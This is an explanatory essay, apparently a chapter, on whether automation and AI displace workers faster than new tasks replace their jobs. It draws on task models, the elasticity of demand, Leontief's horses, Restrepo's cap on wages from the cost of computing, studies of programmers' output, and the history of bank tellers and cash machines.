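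When an industry automates some tasks and creates others in the same five years, the method measures only the difference. If automation cuts the industry's wage bill by 3% and new tasks raise it by 2%, the method records 1% displacement and no reinstatement. The estimates of displacement and reinstatement are therefore both probably too low, though the net figure is less affected. The Bureau of Labor Statistics misses jobs lost and gained within a single workplace for the same reason.

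Labour's share can also fall while employment rises. Suppose an industry with value added of $100 million employs 1,000 people at $60,000 each, so labour's share is 60%. If value added grows to $120 million and employment to 1,100 at the same pay, labour's share falls to 55%. The method would probably record that fall as displacement, even though the industry has 100 more jobs. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a note on research by Autor and the economist Anna Salomons, asks how automation could reduce labour's share without displacing employment. One way, as in this example, is for output to grow faster than the number of workers while both increase.

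The more serious criticism is that labour's share can fall for reasons unrelated to automation. A firm that gains market power can raise its prices without changing its payroll, so profits become a larger share of its income. An American manufacturer may move its most labour-intensive work to Mexico or China. Unions may weaken. In each case the method could count the fall as displacement even though no machine had taken over any task.

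Acemoglu and Restrepo answered by comparing their results with direct evidence on technology. Industries that had installed more robots, or had employed more people in routine jobs, shifted further against labour. Industries with more new job titles and other signs of new tasks shifted in labour's favour. Accounting for Chinese imports and offshoring didn't remove these patterns. This is good evidence that their measure captures automation, but it doesn't show how much of the 0.70% a year comes from automation rather than market power or weaker unions. The evidence that the balance worsened after 1987 is stronger than the evidence for the size of either effect.

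The European evidence also suggests that the balance varies. *Automation and Taxation* reports that before 2008, the spread of information technology was associated with lower national employment but higher wages, while the spread of robots was associated with lower income for both workers and owners of capital. After 2008, the link between robots and incomes disappeared.

### A force towards balance, and its limit

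Acemoglu and Restrepo think that displacement and reinstatement are somewhat related. Automation tends to raise productivity by more than it raises wages, so labour becomes cheaper relative to what firms produce. That makes it more profitable to invent tasks that use people and less profitable to automate further. In *The Race between man and machine* (2018), they call this a "powerful force" towards balanced growth but see "no guarantee" that it is powerful enough.

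If that force worked quickly, reinstatement should have sped up as displacement accelerated after 1987, but in their own estimates reinstatement slowed. Thirty years may be too short a test, since inventors need time to respond and firms to reorganise around new kinds of work. Even a complete recovery would restore labour's share of income but not necessarily the number of jobs, because firms could pay the same share to fewer, better-paid people.

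The force also depends on the price of machines. In the full version of their model, the economy can settle into a balance between automation and new tasks only if capital is not too cheap relative to labour. Below a certain relative cost, firms keep automating until no tasks are left for people. Ricardo described the same limit in a letter of June 1821, writing that if machinery could do everything that workers did, "there would be no demand for labor".

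## The case that AI will stop the replacement

Several companies are now trying to build the machine Ricardo described in his letter, one that can do everything workers do. The heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI expect to have AI within a decade that outperforms people at every economically useful task, according to *A World Without Work* (Susskind, 2026), a lecture that restates the argument of his 2020 book of the same name. Researchers call such a system artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

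People who think AI will stop new jobs from replacing lost ones can accept that new jobs did replace those lost to earlier machines. A power loom could weave but couldn't drive a train or keep accounts, so displaced workers and their children could move into tasks that no machine could do. If AI can learn new tasks as fast as they appear, displaced workers will have no such tasks to move into.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide jobs into very small tasks, such as reading a text or judging whether an answer is good enough, and argue that new jobs only combine these old tasks in new ways. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what an AI system's output should look like, writes a request, reads the result and decides whether to try again. People did all of this long before the job existed. If AI can already do each of the small tasks, it can do a new job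 as soon as somebody invents it. One objection is that a job also involves coordinating the tasks over weeks or months, but Korinek and Suh would count that as another task for AI to learn.

### Leontief's horses

The economist Wassily Leontief (1983), in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, predicted that people would become less important in production, just as horses had on farms, where tractors eventually replaced them all. A year before, he had explained that earlier machines replaced human muscle, but computers were taking over "the functions of the human nervous system" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2016).

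For most of the nineteenth century, machines seemed to pose no threat to horses. Railways replaced stagecoaches, yet the number of horses and mules in the United States rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to Brynjolfsson and McAfee's *Labor in the Second Machine Age*. Then the internal combustion engine arrived. Early tractors could do only some of a horse's work, and according to a 1915 sales booklet for farmers, "some horses will always have to be kept" for light jobs. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that even in 1940 most farms had horses or mules and no tractor, while only 5% had a tractor and no horses or mules. But tractors kept improving, and horses lost almost all of their remaining work.

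People could not have foreseen the replacement of horses from statistics on output per horse. Leontief (1979) pointed out in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* that if the harvest stays the same while the number of horses falls, the harvest per horse goes up. If 100 horses work on a harvest of 1,000 tonnes, each accounts for 10 tonnes. If tractors replace 80 of them, each remaining horse accounts for 50 tonnes, although horses are now a worse buy than before. Acemoglu and Johnson's nearly automated warehouse has the same gap between average and marginal productivity.

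The comparison with horses has weaknesses. Horses couldn't learn a trade, own a tractor or vote for a government that would support them. A discussion beneath *Learning (more) from horse employment history* suggests that AI could lower the cost of living more broadly than tractors did, so people might get by on wages that would once have been too low. Leontief's forecast has also had more than forty years to come true, and far more Americans have jobs now than in 1983. But the computers of those decades could do only tasks that programmers could spell out as rules, so they were a weak test of what he feared.

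### Susskind's shrinking refuge

Susskind accepts the compensation effects but argues that AI can weaken all of them at once. The extra spending creates jobs only if people are better placed than machines to produce what customers now want. As machines take over more tasks, a process Susskind calls "task encroachment", they meet more of the extra demand.

His example is chess. After losing to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, the world champion Garry Kasparov argued that a person and a computer playing together would beat any computer playing alone. In a 2005 online tournament open to any mixture of people and computers, such teams beat the strongest computers. But in 2017 Google's AlphaZero taught itself chess in a day by playing against itself, then beat the best existing program over 100 games without losing one. According to the economist Tyler Cowen, whom Susskind quotes, human partners now add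 "absolutely nothing" to a chess computer. The combination was better only while the person could contribute something the machine couldn't.

Chess is an easy case for AI, since the rules never change and the result is always clear. Susskind's evidence from the wider economy is weaker. British farms produce about five times as much as in 1860 with a tenth of the workers, and British factories produce about 150% more than in 1948 with 40% of the workers. An industry can therefore grow while it sheds jobs, but most of the people who would have worked on these farms and in these factories found jobs in other industries. The figures don't show whether that will continue. Susskind also reports that industries created in the twenty-first century employed only 0.5% of American workers in 2010. Those industries were at most ten years old, so this count, like Marx's count of railway and telegraph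 workers in 1861, came too early to show how many people new industries would eventually employ.

Acemoglu and Restrepo suggested that falling wages would encourage inventors to create new tasks for people. According to Diana's (2020) summary of *A World Without Work*, Susskind answers that people may one day look as feeble beside machines as horses do now. Inventors would then design the new tasks for machines.

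Susskind calls this outcome possible but not inevitable. He expects there to be enough jobs in the short and medium term, although many people will lack the skills for them, live in the wrong place or not want them. After that, he expects a slow "withering" of the demand for human work. He says people will probably always do some things better than machines, but nothing guarantees enough demand for those things to keep everyone in well-paid work.

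### Amodei's warning

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei forecast that AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% and eliminate many entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He could imagine a country that had cured cancer and whose economy was growing by 10% a year while a fifth of its people had no job. Axios suggested that companies might first stop advertising new posts, then stop replacing people who leave, and finally replace their staff with AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on their own.

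Even if AI couldn't do everything, unemployment would rise sharply if it removed old jobs much faster than firms created new ones. Axios acknowledged that new jobs could still outnumber the lost ones eventually. At the time, people mostly used AI to help with their work, but Amodei expected companies to shift towards having it do the work instead within "a couple of years or less".

The five years in Amodei's forecast run until May 2030. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, so the low end of his range would mean six more unemployed people for every hundred in the labour force. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amodei had also changed his emphasis by then.

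Critics say Amodei's warnings are advertising, because they make Anthropic's products sound powerful. But he has also proposed a tax on AI companies' revenue, perhaps 3%, which would cost Anthropic money.

### How the cost of computing caps wages

Pascual Restrepo, who developed the task model with Acemoglu, has worked out what would happen to wages if AI could do every kind of work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, assumes that AI can do any job if it has enough computing power and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. An employer then won't pay a person more than it would cost to have AI do the same work:

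highest wage = computing power needed for the work × price of computing power.

Suppose a town has 100 bookkeepers who earn $30 an hour, and AI needs 10 units of computing power to do an hour of their work equally well. Suppose also that no other job would pay them more.

| Price of one unit | Cost of an hour's work by AI | Bookkeepers' hourly wage | Jobs if people accept any wage | Jobs if nobody can or will work for under $12 |
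|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | $50 | $30 | 100 | 100 |
| $2.00 | $20 | $20 | 100 | 100 |
| $0.50 | $5 | $5 | 100 | 0 |

If AI costs $50 an hour, it makes no difference to the bookkeepers. At $20, they have to match its price, and their pay falls by a third. At $5, they can all keep their jobs by accepting a sixth of their original pay, and a count of jobs would show no loss. But if a minimum wage, unemployment benefits or the cost of getting to work rules out wages below $12, an AI price of $5 eliminates all 100 jobs.

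Restrepo's model and Korinek and Suh's both assume that wages adjust until everyone who wants a job has one. They therefore predict low pay rather than mass unemployment, with jobs disappearing only where something stops pay from falling far enough.

The cap on wages doesn't fall to zero, because computing power always has other uses. In Restrepo's model, its price settles at the value of what one more unit can produce, so wages also settle at a fixed level while the economy keeps growing. Suppose a country's people can together do as much work as 100 units of computing power. If the country has 100 units, workers receive half of all income. If it has 9,900 units, they receive 1%, though their total pay is the same in both cases.

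Total wages may even be higher than they were before AI. In Restrepo's proof, a small group of workers moves to a zone without AI and produces exactly what people produced before. If they earned less outside the zone than they could produce inside it, moving there would raise the country's output, and in a competitive economy they would already have moved. Total wages therefore can't end up below their old level, although people with particular skills can lose heavily. Horses couldn't move to such a zone, because farmers owned both them and the land.

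The argument assumes that no other resource is scarce. A zone without AI would still need land and energy, and it might have to outbid data centres for them. Restrepo thinks the possible loss to workers is limited even then, partly because AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land. He also starts from an economy with no computing power at all, whereas many people today earn more because they already work with machines.

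### A race between automation and investment

Korinek and Suh include those machines, and in their model wages can collapse even before AI can do everything. As in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, displacement pushes wages down while higher productivity pushes them up. Investment in more machines and buildings also raises wages, because it gives each worker more capital to work with.

Workers keep their advantage as long as

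capital ÷ labour > share of tasks that machines can do ÷ share that only people can do.

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, the tipping point comes when machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91%. In Korinek and Suh's example with this ratio, wages rise until machines can do a little over 80% of tasks, reaching nearly seven times their starting level. They then fall by about 85%, back to what they would be with no machines at all, even though the long rise gave good reason to expect further gains.

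They simulate four possible futures.

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Grow by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Everything within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Aggressive AGI | Everything within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
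| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, but a long list of hard ones remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

The results depend mostly on whether there is a limit to how hard human work can be for a machine, which nobody has been able to test. If there is, AI eventually reaches it and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If harder tasks always remain, the outcome depends on how fast AI takes over tasks. With the values Korinek and Suh chose, wages keep growing as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18% a year. The two AGI dates come from a 2023 guess by Geoffrey Hinton, whose earlier forecast about radiologists was wrong.

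Two variations have opposite effects on wages. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even under business as usual, because the shortage holds back investment. If AI also speeds up research, it can raise the productivity of everything, including human work, and wages can grow again after a collapse.

### Scarce computing power, bottlenecks and the human touch

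Many economists reply with the theory of comparative advantage, which Ricardo also developed. Even if AI is better than people at everything, its owners will use it where it earns the most and leave other work to people. Suppose an hour of computing power can either do chemistry worth $100 or answer a company's telephones, which a receptionist does for $20. The owner will sell it for chemistry, and the receptionist will keep the job. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common version of this hope, in which people are to AI as ants are to people but the two can still gain from trade.

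Comparative advantage would leave people with something to do, but it doesn't guarantee them a decent wage. As owners build more data centres, they run out of high-value chemistry work for the computers. Once the computing power that could do an hour of the receptionist's work would add only $5 in chemistry, owners do better using it to answer telephones, and the receptionist can't charge more than $5 an hour. Comparative advantage therefore protects pay only while computing power is scarce enough to be worth more in other work.

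Restrepo adds that people and AI couldn't divide the work between them forever. AI's output would grow with the supply of computing power while human output stayed fixed, so whatever people made would become scarce. It would then be worthwhile to have AI make that too. He also compares AI to a very large country trading with a small one, which in Ricardo's theory may produce both goods and set their relative price.

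A shortage of computers can still protect workers for some time. Korinek and Suh consider a case where AI suddenly becomes able to do a large group of tasks, but nobody has yet built the computers to run it. People keep doing the work at first, and their wages fall as the computers arrive. Once machines have taken over all of these tasks, further investment raises wages again, provided that other tasks remain for people.

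Another reply is that some tasks will remain bottlenecks, as in Autor's O-ring argument. If AI can draft a thousand contracts a day but a lawyer has to approve each one, approval limits how much the firm can sell, and lawyers become more valuable. Restrepo defines a bottleneck as work without which the economy can't keep growing, such as producing food and energy. He finds that workers with the skills for bottleneck work may earn a large premium until AI can do the last of their tasks, when their pay drops to the cost of the computing needed to do the same work. Pay can drop suddenly if computing power is already plentiful when researchers make the necessary breakthroughs, but AI spreads gradually if there isn't yet enough computing power to use them widely.

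The bottleneck argument can also fail before AI learns the last task. A bottleneck may employ very few people. If everyone else can retrain for it, they will push down the pay. If they can't, a shrinking group of experts will earn more and more while the rest compete with machines. Bottlenecks would keep most people in well-paid jobs only if they employed large numbers and ordinary workers could do the work.

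The strongest reply is that people want some services from other people. Restrepo mentions hospitality and live performance, and Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges. Suppose workers now receive 60% of national income. If AI makes the economy ten times as large, spending just 6% of income on human services would keep workers' total pay as high as before. Pay would then rise with the economy, as long as that share did not shrink.

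In his model, Restrepo rules this out by assuming that enough computing power can make up for any lack of a human touch. He asks whether patients would insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the world's best therapists, knew its patients perfectly and never got tired. People may still do some of this work because the computing power is more useful elsewhere, but the work can't pay more than the cap, or it would be worth automating.

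That assumption is plausible for therapy but much less so for a wedding or a football match, where customers are partly paying for the presence of people. Korinek and Suh describe two ways this preference for people could stop protecting jobs. Machines might become so much better that refusing them seems wrong, for instance if AI judges were clearly fairer than human ones. Or robots might become so lifelike that customers can't tell them from people. A government could reserve jobs for people by law, but in their simulation of a country that limits automation to keep wages growing, the country eventually loses almost all of the output it could have had.

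### What AI does now, and how quickly firms change

As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. At Anthropic, it wrote more than 90% of the code in September, according to the company's filing to go public. Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

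Those figures are the most direct evidence that AI can take over new work almost as soon as it appears, because the growth of AI created many of the jobs in AI research. However, they come from one company in the industry best placed to use AI, and they measure who does the work rather than how many people the company employs.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They argue that how fast it transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. Offices have similar delays because somebody has to redesign the work, check the results and take responsibility for mistakes. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on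 earlier work with Kapoor, Narayanan expects the effects to unfold "over decades" and says of labour that "everything will change yet mostly stay the same".

Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This suggests that success at coding and mathematics is a poor guide to how soon AI will do the open-ended parts of most jobs. The result is weaker evidence of a lasting limit, because better agents will soon follow, which is why the group plans to repeat the test regularly.

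Slow adoption is a good argument against Amodei's five-year timeline. It also gives investment time to keep up in Korinek and Suh's model, provided that some tasks always remain for people. But if AI can eventually do everything at a low enough cost, slow adoption only postpones the fall in wages. Farmers took decades to adopt tractors, which kept millions of horses at work for longer, but tractors eventually replaced them.

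## When cheaper output means more workers, and when it means fewer

Optimists and pessimists agree that automation usually makes products cheaper, but they disagree about how much more customers will then buy. An industry can automate most of its work and still need more workers if customers buy far more, but it needs fewer if customers already have nearly all they want. Which outcome occurs depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by 1%.

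### Why the dividing line is 1

An industry's employment equals its output divided by its output per worker. For small changes, measured in per cent,

change in jobs = change in output − change in output per worker.

Suppose that labour is the industry's only cost, wages stay the same, and competition makes firms pass the whole saving on to customers. A 1% rise in output per worker then cuts the price by about 1%, and sales rise by 1% times the elasticity. Putting that into the equation gives

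change in jobs = (price elasticity − 1) × change in output per worker.

Jobs therefore grow if the elasticity is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1. Faster automation makes the change bigger but doesn't alter its direction.

In a hypothetical trade, 1,000 people each make 10 chairs a week. A chair sells for $100, and each worker earns $1,000 a week. A new tool doubles each worker's output to 20 chairs a week, and the price halves to $50.

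| Price elasticity | Chairs sold per week | Workers needed | Customers' weekly spending on chairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the tool) | 10,000 | 1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 14,100 | 707 | $707,000 |
| 1 | 20,000 | 1,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 2 | 40,000 | 2,000 | $2,000,000 |

With an elasticity of 2, halving the price quadruples sales, and the trade takes on another 1,000 people. With an elasticity of 0.5, sales rise by only 41%, and 293 people lose their jobs. The dividing line is 1 because everything customers spend on chairs goes to the workers as wages, so the trade can employ more people at the same pay only if total spending rises.

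### Cotton, steel and cars

In *Automation and Jobs* (2019), the economist James Bessen used up to two centuries of American data on cotton textiles, steel and cars to work out why automation sometimes came with job growth and sometimes with job losses. All three industries added workers for decades while output per worker rose fast, then lost workers as output per worker kept rising.

In the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles grew nearly thirtyfold, but Americans' consumption of cotton cloth grew a hundredfold, according to Bessen's companion chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019). These figures imply that the work needed to make the cloth more than tripled. Machines took over 98% of the labour in weaving a yard of cloth, yet the number of weaving jobs rose, according to Bessen's *Why automation doesn't mean a robot is going to take your job*. Each weaver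 could make 50 times as much cloth, so sales had to grow more than fiftyfold for the number of jobs to rise.

American mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth went from more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, and steelmaking went from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Imports explain some of the losses, especially after the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the fall since the 1950s to technology and changing demand. By his estimates, which he calls very rough, the price elasticity of demand fell from far above 1 to almost zero.

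| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Bessen argues that people's demand for cloth was eventually satisfied. In a column also called *Automation and jobs*, Bessen writes that the average adult in the early nineteenth century had one set of clothes, so people bought much more cloth when it got cheaper. By the mid-twentieth century most people had full closets and were using cloth for curtains and upholstery, so a further fall in the price didn't make them buy much more.

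He models this with an idea from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that people value the same product differently in different uses. When stone is expensive, they buy it only where no other material will do. When the price falls, they also pave roads with it. Customers buy for every use worth more to them than the price. Suppose the uses of cloth are spread evenly in value from nothing to $10 a yard, and the price halves each time output per worker doubles.

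| Price per yard | Share of uses worth the price | Output per worker | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 20% | 1 | 100 |
| $4 | 60% | 2 | 150 |
| $2 | 80% | 4 | 100 |
| $1 | 90% | 8 | 56 |

The first halving of the price triples sales and adds 50 jobs. The second raises sales by a third and removes those 50 jobs. Automation proceeds at the same rate throughout, but fewer uses remain that a lower price would make worthwhile. Bessen proves that several other common distributions of value also give demand an elasticity above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones. One of them, the lognormal, accounts for at least 98% of the variation in consumption per person in each of the three industries.

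Americans also became much richer over this period, which could have raised demand even if prices had not fallen. Bessen thinks prices mattered more in these industries. Between 1810 and 2011, real income per person rose thirtyfold, but output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold, and the inflation-adjusted price of cloth fell roughly a thousandfold.

This history is good evidence against the belief that automating an industry must shrink it, but it is less useful for forecasting. Cotton, steel and cars all became giant industries, so they were likely to have had a long period of elastic demand, and a flexible curve will usually fit fast growth that levels off. Economists also learned the elasticities only afterwards. To predict how AI will affect employment in accounting, for example, they would need to know how much more accounting people would buy at prices nobody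 has yet charged. Bessen himself says there is "no guarantee" that AI will enter markets like these three.

### Where the simple rule goes wrong

Prices may not fall. If the chair makers face little competition and keep charging $100, they sell the same 10,000 chairs with 500 workers, and the elasticity makes no difference.

Labour is also rarely the only cost. If wages are 40% of the cost of a chair, halving the labour in it can lower the price by at most 20%, even if the new tool is free. The trade still has to double its sales to keep all its workers, which would take an elasticity of about 3. The elasticity a single industry needs to avoid losing jobs is therefore often well above 1.

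Bessen disagrees with Acemoglu and Restrepo about "so-so" automation. He argues that slow productivity growth can't explain the job losses in textiles and steel, because output per worker grew at similar rates when jobs were increasing and when they were disappearing. That is a fair point about those industries, but his model assumes automation makes each worker more productive and leaves out the cost of the machine. A self-checkout machine that is barely cheaper than a cashier leaves very little saving to pass on to customers, so even highly elastic demand would not bring the job back.

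International trade can reduce or increase employment in a country's automating industries. American employment fell below the predictions of Bessen's model after 1982 in steel and after 1995 in textiles, because foreign producers met more of the demand. A country that automates before its rivals can increase its exports quickly and add jobs, partly at the expense of workers abroad. A single firm that undercuts its competitors can likewise add jobs partly at the expense of workers at other firms, so a firm's hiring after it automates is a poor guide to employment in the whole industry.

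Customers and firms also take time to respond. Esposito and Zhang simulate an economy in which existing products can't expand immediately. A sudden gain in efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6% at once, but if the same gain is spread over seven years, hours dip by only a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they suggest that fast adoption can cut hours even where demand eventually responds enough to restore them.

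If machines do all of the work, demand for the product no longer creates jobs making it. Complete automation has been rare. Bessen finds that automation eliminated only one of about 270 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator. People who expect AI to do everything think complete automation will become common, and Bessen limits his argument to the ten or twenty years after 2019 partly because of that possibility.

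For the replacement ratio, the rule's most important limit is that it covers only the industry that automates. With an elasticity of 0.5, customers spend $293,000 a week less on chairs. If total spending in the economy holds up, that money goes to other industries and can pay 293 people there $1,000 a week. Marx's carpet factory showed that it might not hold up. With an elasticity of 2, customers spend an extra $1 million a week on chairs. If total spending doesn't change, that money comes from other industries, which lose 1,000 jobs. In this simple case, the total number of jobs depends on total spending, and the elasticity affects only which industries they are in. Job gains or losses in an automating industry therefore don't prove that automation creates or destroys jobs overall.

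### AI and the output of programmers

Software is a good place to study AI's effect on demand, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. A programmer saves a batch of changes as a "commit", then submits a "pull request" asking colleagues to review the changes and add them to the product. When a version is ready for users, the team publishes a "release".

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each person who began using an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that write code alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone, to 180%. But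 the number of projects people worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases by 30%.

Developers might start using AI just before a busy project, which would make the tools look better than they are. To check this, Demirer and colleagues measured what happened when developers adopted two products without AI. Commits showed no lasting change after developers adopted one product and rose 23% after they adopted the other, compared with 109% for the AI agents that work alongside the programmer. Some of the AI effect may therefore reflect timing, but probably not most of it.

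Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink before release because people still have to review, test and combine the code. This is Autor's O-ring argument again, with human reviewers as the slow step. The smaller gain in releases means fewer jobs are at risk. If output per developer rose by 180%, firms could meet unchanged demand with 36% of their developers, but if it rose by 30%, they would need 77%.

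*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at one software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their pull requests within twelve months. They reached the target in April 2026, when the average developer submitted 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. Part of the rise was shared by all developers, whether or not they used AI. The paper's main estimate, an increase of 46%, comes from comparing the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change in colleagues' output over the same months.

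The target gave people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces, but the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share that undid earlier changes did not rise. Reviewers had twice as many pull requests to check, and the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% as the company handed more of the checking to software. He and his colleagues say their evidence doesn't show how much the extra code is worth. They also consider the company close to a best case, because it put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects. In code begun before 2022, the gain was only about 12% and could have been due to chance.

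The company's spending on its main AI tool reached $856 per developer per month by April 2026. That is about 8% of the median American developer's pay, so if a pull request is a fair unit of output, AI made each one much cheaper. Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number per developer doubled, which implies that about 50% more people were submitting code. Some of them were managers who had returned to programming, and a growing company would have hired anyway. Still, the company did not halve the number of people writing code when output per person doubled.

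### More apps, but no more use of them

More code creates lasting work for programmers only if somebody wants the result. Demirer and colleagues looked for signs of this in four large software marketplaces. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before spring 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, and new Android apps recovered somewhat after years of decline. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, had no such increase.

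People did not use more new software as a result. Total downloads of each month's new Android apps over their first three months stayed roughly level, as did the total number of ratings for new iPhone apps. Downloads of new Chrome extensions fell. The share of new iPhone apps that got fewer than ten ratings in their first three months rose from 79% to 86%.

This is only weakly comparable to cotton in the late twentieth century, when customers already had enough. Many apps are free, so cheaper programming can't lower their price, and people have only so many hours to spend on their phones. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are poor or people haven't found them yet.

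App stores also leave out much of programmers' work. A bank that improves its fraud checks or a factory that rewrites its stock system doesn't publish an app. Neither does a company that uses AI agents to build a tool it would once have bought, the practice examined in *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026). That practice could increase the amount of software in use while reducing software firms' sales. The flat downloads are therefore evidence of weak demand for more consumer apps, but they are little guide to demand for software in general.

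### Programmers, developers and the official count

US statistics divide software workers into two main occupations, programmers, who write and test code, and developers, who work out what users need and design the software, though some also write code. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Employment for computer programmers in the U.S. has plummeted to its lowest* that there were fewer programmers than at any time since 1980. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 121,000 programmers in 2024 and expected 6% fewer by 2034.

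Developers held 1,717,800 jobs in 2025, about 14 times as many as programmers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. The Bureau projects that developer jobs will grow 10% by 2035, compared with 3% for all occupations. Headlines about vanishing programmers and booming demand for developers can therefore both be accurate.

Computers have often had this effect within an industry. For example, graphic designers with computers took over typesetters' work. Bessen found that American occupations that used computers more grew about 1.7% a year faster, but largely at the expense of other occupations in the same industries. After accounting for those losses, computer use was associated with growth of only 0.45% a year, and he doesn't claim that computers caused it. Developers may likewise be taking over programmers' work, and employers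 may also be giving similar jobs a new title.

The projected growth in developer jobs wouldn't prove that demand for software is elastic, even if it came true. Elasticity measures how much more customers buy because the price has fallen. The Bureau's reasons for the growth include new AI and robotics products, connected devices and worries about security, which would raise demand for software at any price.

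Payroll figures from software companies are less encouraging than the projection. *Employment for Information*, an official index in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, shows that employment at software publishers rose by 27% between 2020 and 2022 but only 1% between 2022 and 2024, with a slight fall in 2024. But software publishers employ just 10% of developers. The largest share, 29%, work in computer systems design, where firms build and run systems for other businesses.

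AI probably did not cause most of that slowdown. Hiring had surged during the pandemic, interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and the first widely used coding agent arrived only in February 2025. The official count of developers is slow to reflect change because the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) combines answers that employers gave between November 2022 and May 2025. A sudden fall in the last few months would show up only in part. Totals can also hide losses among young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI.

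Employment in software has so far neither fallen nor risen sharply as coding has become cheaper. That would fit an elasticity of demand near 1, but it would also fit a low elasticity hidden by the boom in AI investment, or a high one hidden by expensive borrowing. To tell these apart, economists would need to know how far the price of business software has fallen and how much more of it customers have bought. Neither the two studies of programmers nor the official job counts measure that.

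## Bank tellers, cash machines and online banking

Bank tellers work at a branch counter, where they cash cheques, take deposits and answer questions about accounts. American banks began installing cash machines around 1970. The machines could soon do much of the tellers' work, but for nearly forty years the number of tellers did not fall. Since 2007 it has fallen by about 40%. Optimists about automation usually cite the years before 2007, while pessimists usually cite the decline since then.

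### Why cash machines led to more branches

Bessen found that the average urban branch in the United States needed about 20 tellers in 1988 but only 13 in 2004. Over the same years the number of urban branches grew by 43%.

If 100 branches have 20 tellers each, they employ 2,000 in all. Cutting each branch to 13 tellers eliminates 700 jobs. If the number of branches then grows to 143, the 43 new ones employ 559 tellers, which brings the total to 1,859 and makes up for about 80% of the loss. The number of branches would have to grow by 54% to make up for all of it.

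Banks opened more branches partly because each one had become cheaper to run. Suppose a new branch would bring in $900,000 a year and its only cost is tellers, at $50,000 each. With 20 tellers it would lose $100,000 a year, so the bank wouldn't open it, but with 13 it would make $250,000. People often chose the bank with the nearest branch at the time, so a bank that didn't take a site risked losing customers to one that did. Banks' demand for branches was elastic, much as consumers' demand for cotton cloth had been.

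Autor describes how tellers also came to spend less time handling cash and more on what banks call relationship banking, which means getting to know customers and selling them credit cards, loans and investments. That gave banks another reason to keep tellers after machines could hand out cash.

Deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches. Many states gradually relaxed long-standing limits on how many branches a bank could have and where, and the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994 then allowed banks to open branches across state lines. If a branch would have opened even without cash machines, its 13 teller jobs can't be credited to the machines, and without them it would have employed 20 tellers. The replacement ratio therefore depends on how many of the 43 new branches opened because of the machines.

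| New branches due to cash machines | Tellers if there had been no machines | Jobs removed by machines | Jobs added in branches due to machines | Replacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,000 | 700 | 559 | 0.80 |
| Half | 2,430 | 850 | 280 | 0.33 |
| None | 2,860 | 1,001 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows end with 1,859 tellers, and Bessen's figures fit each of them because the rules on opening branches loosened while cash machines were spreading. The truth most likely lies between the top and bottom rows, since a bank that had just gained the right to expand would open more branches if each one was cheap to staff.

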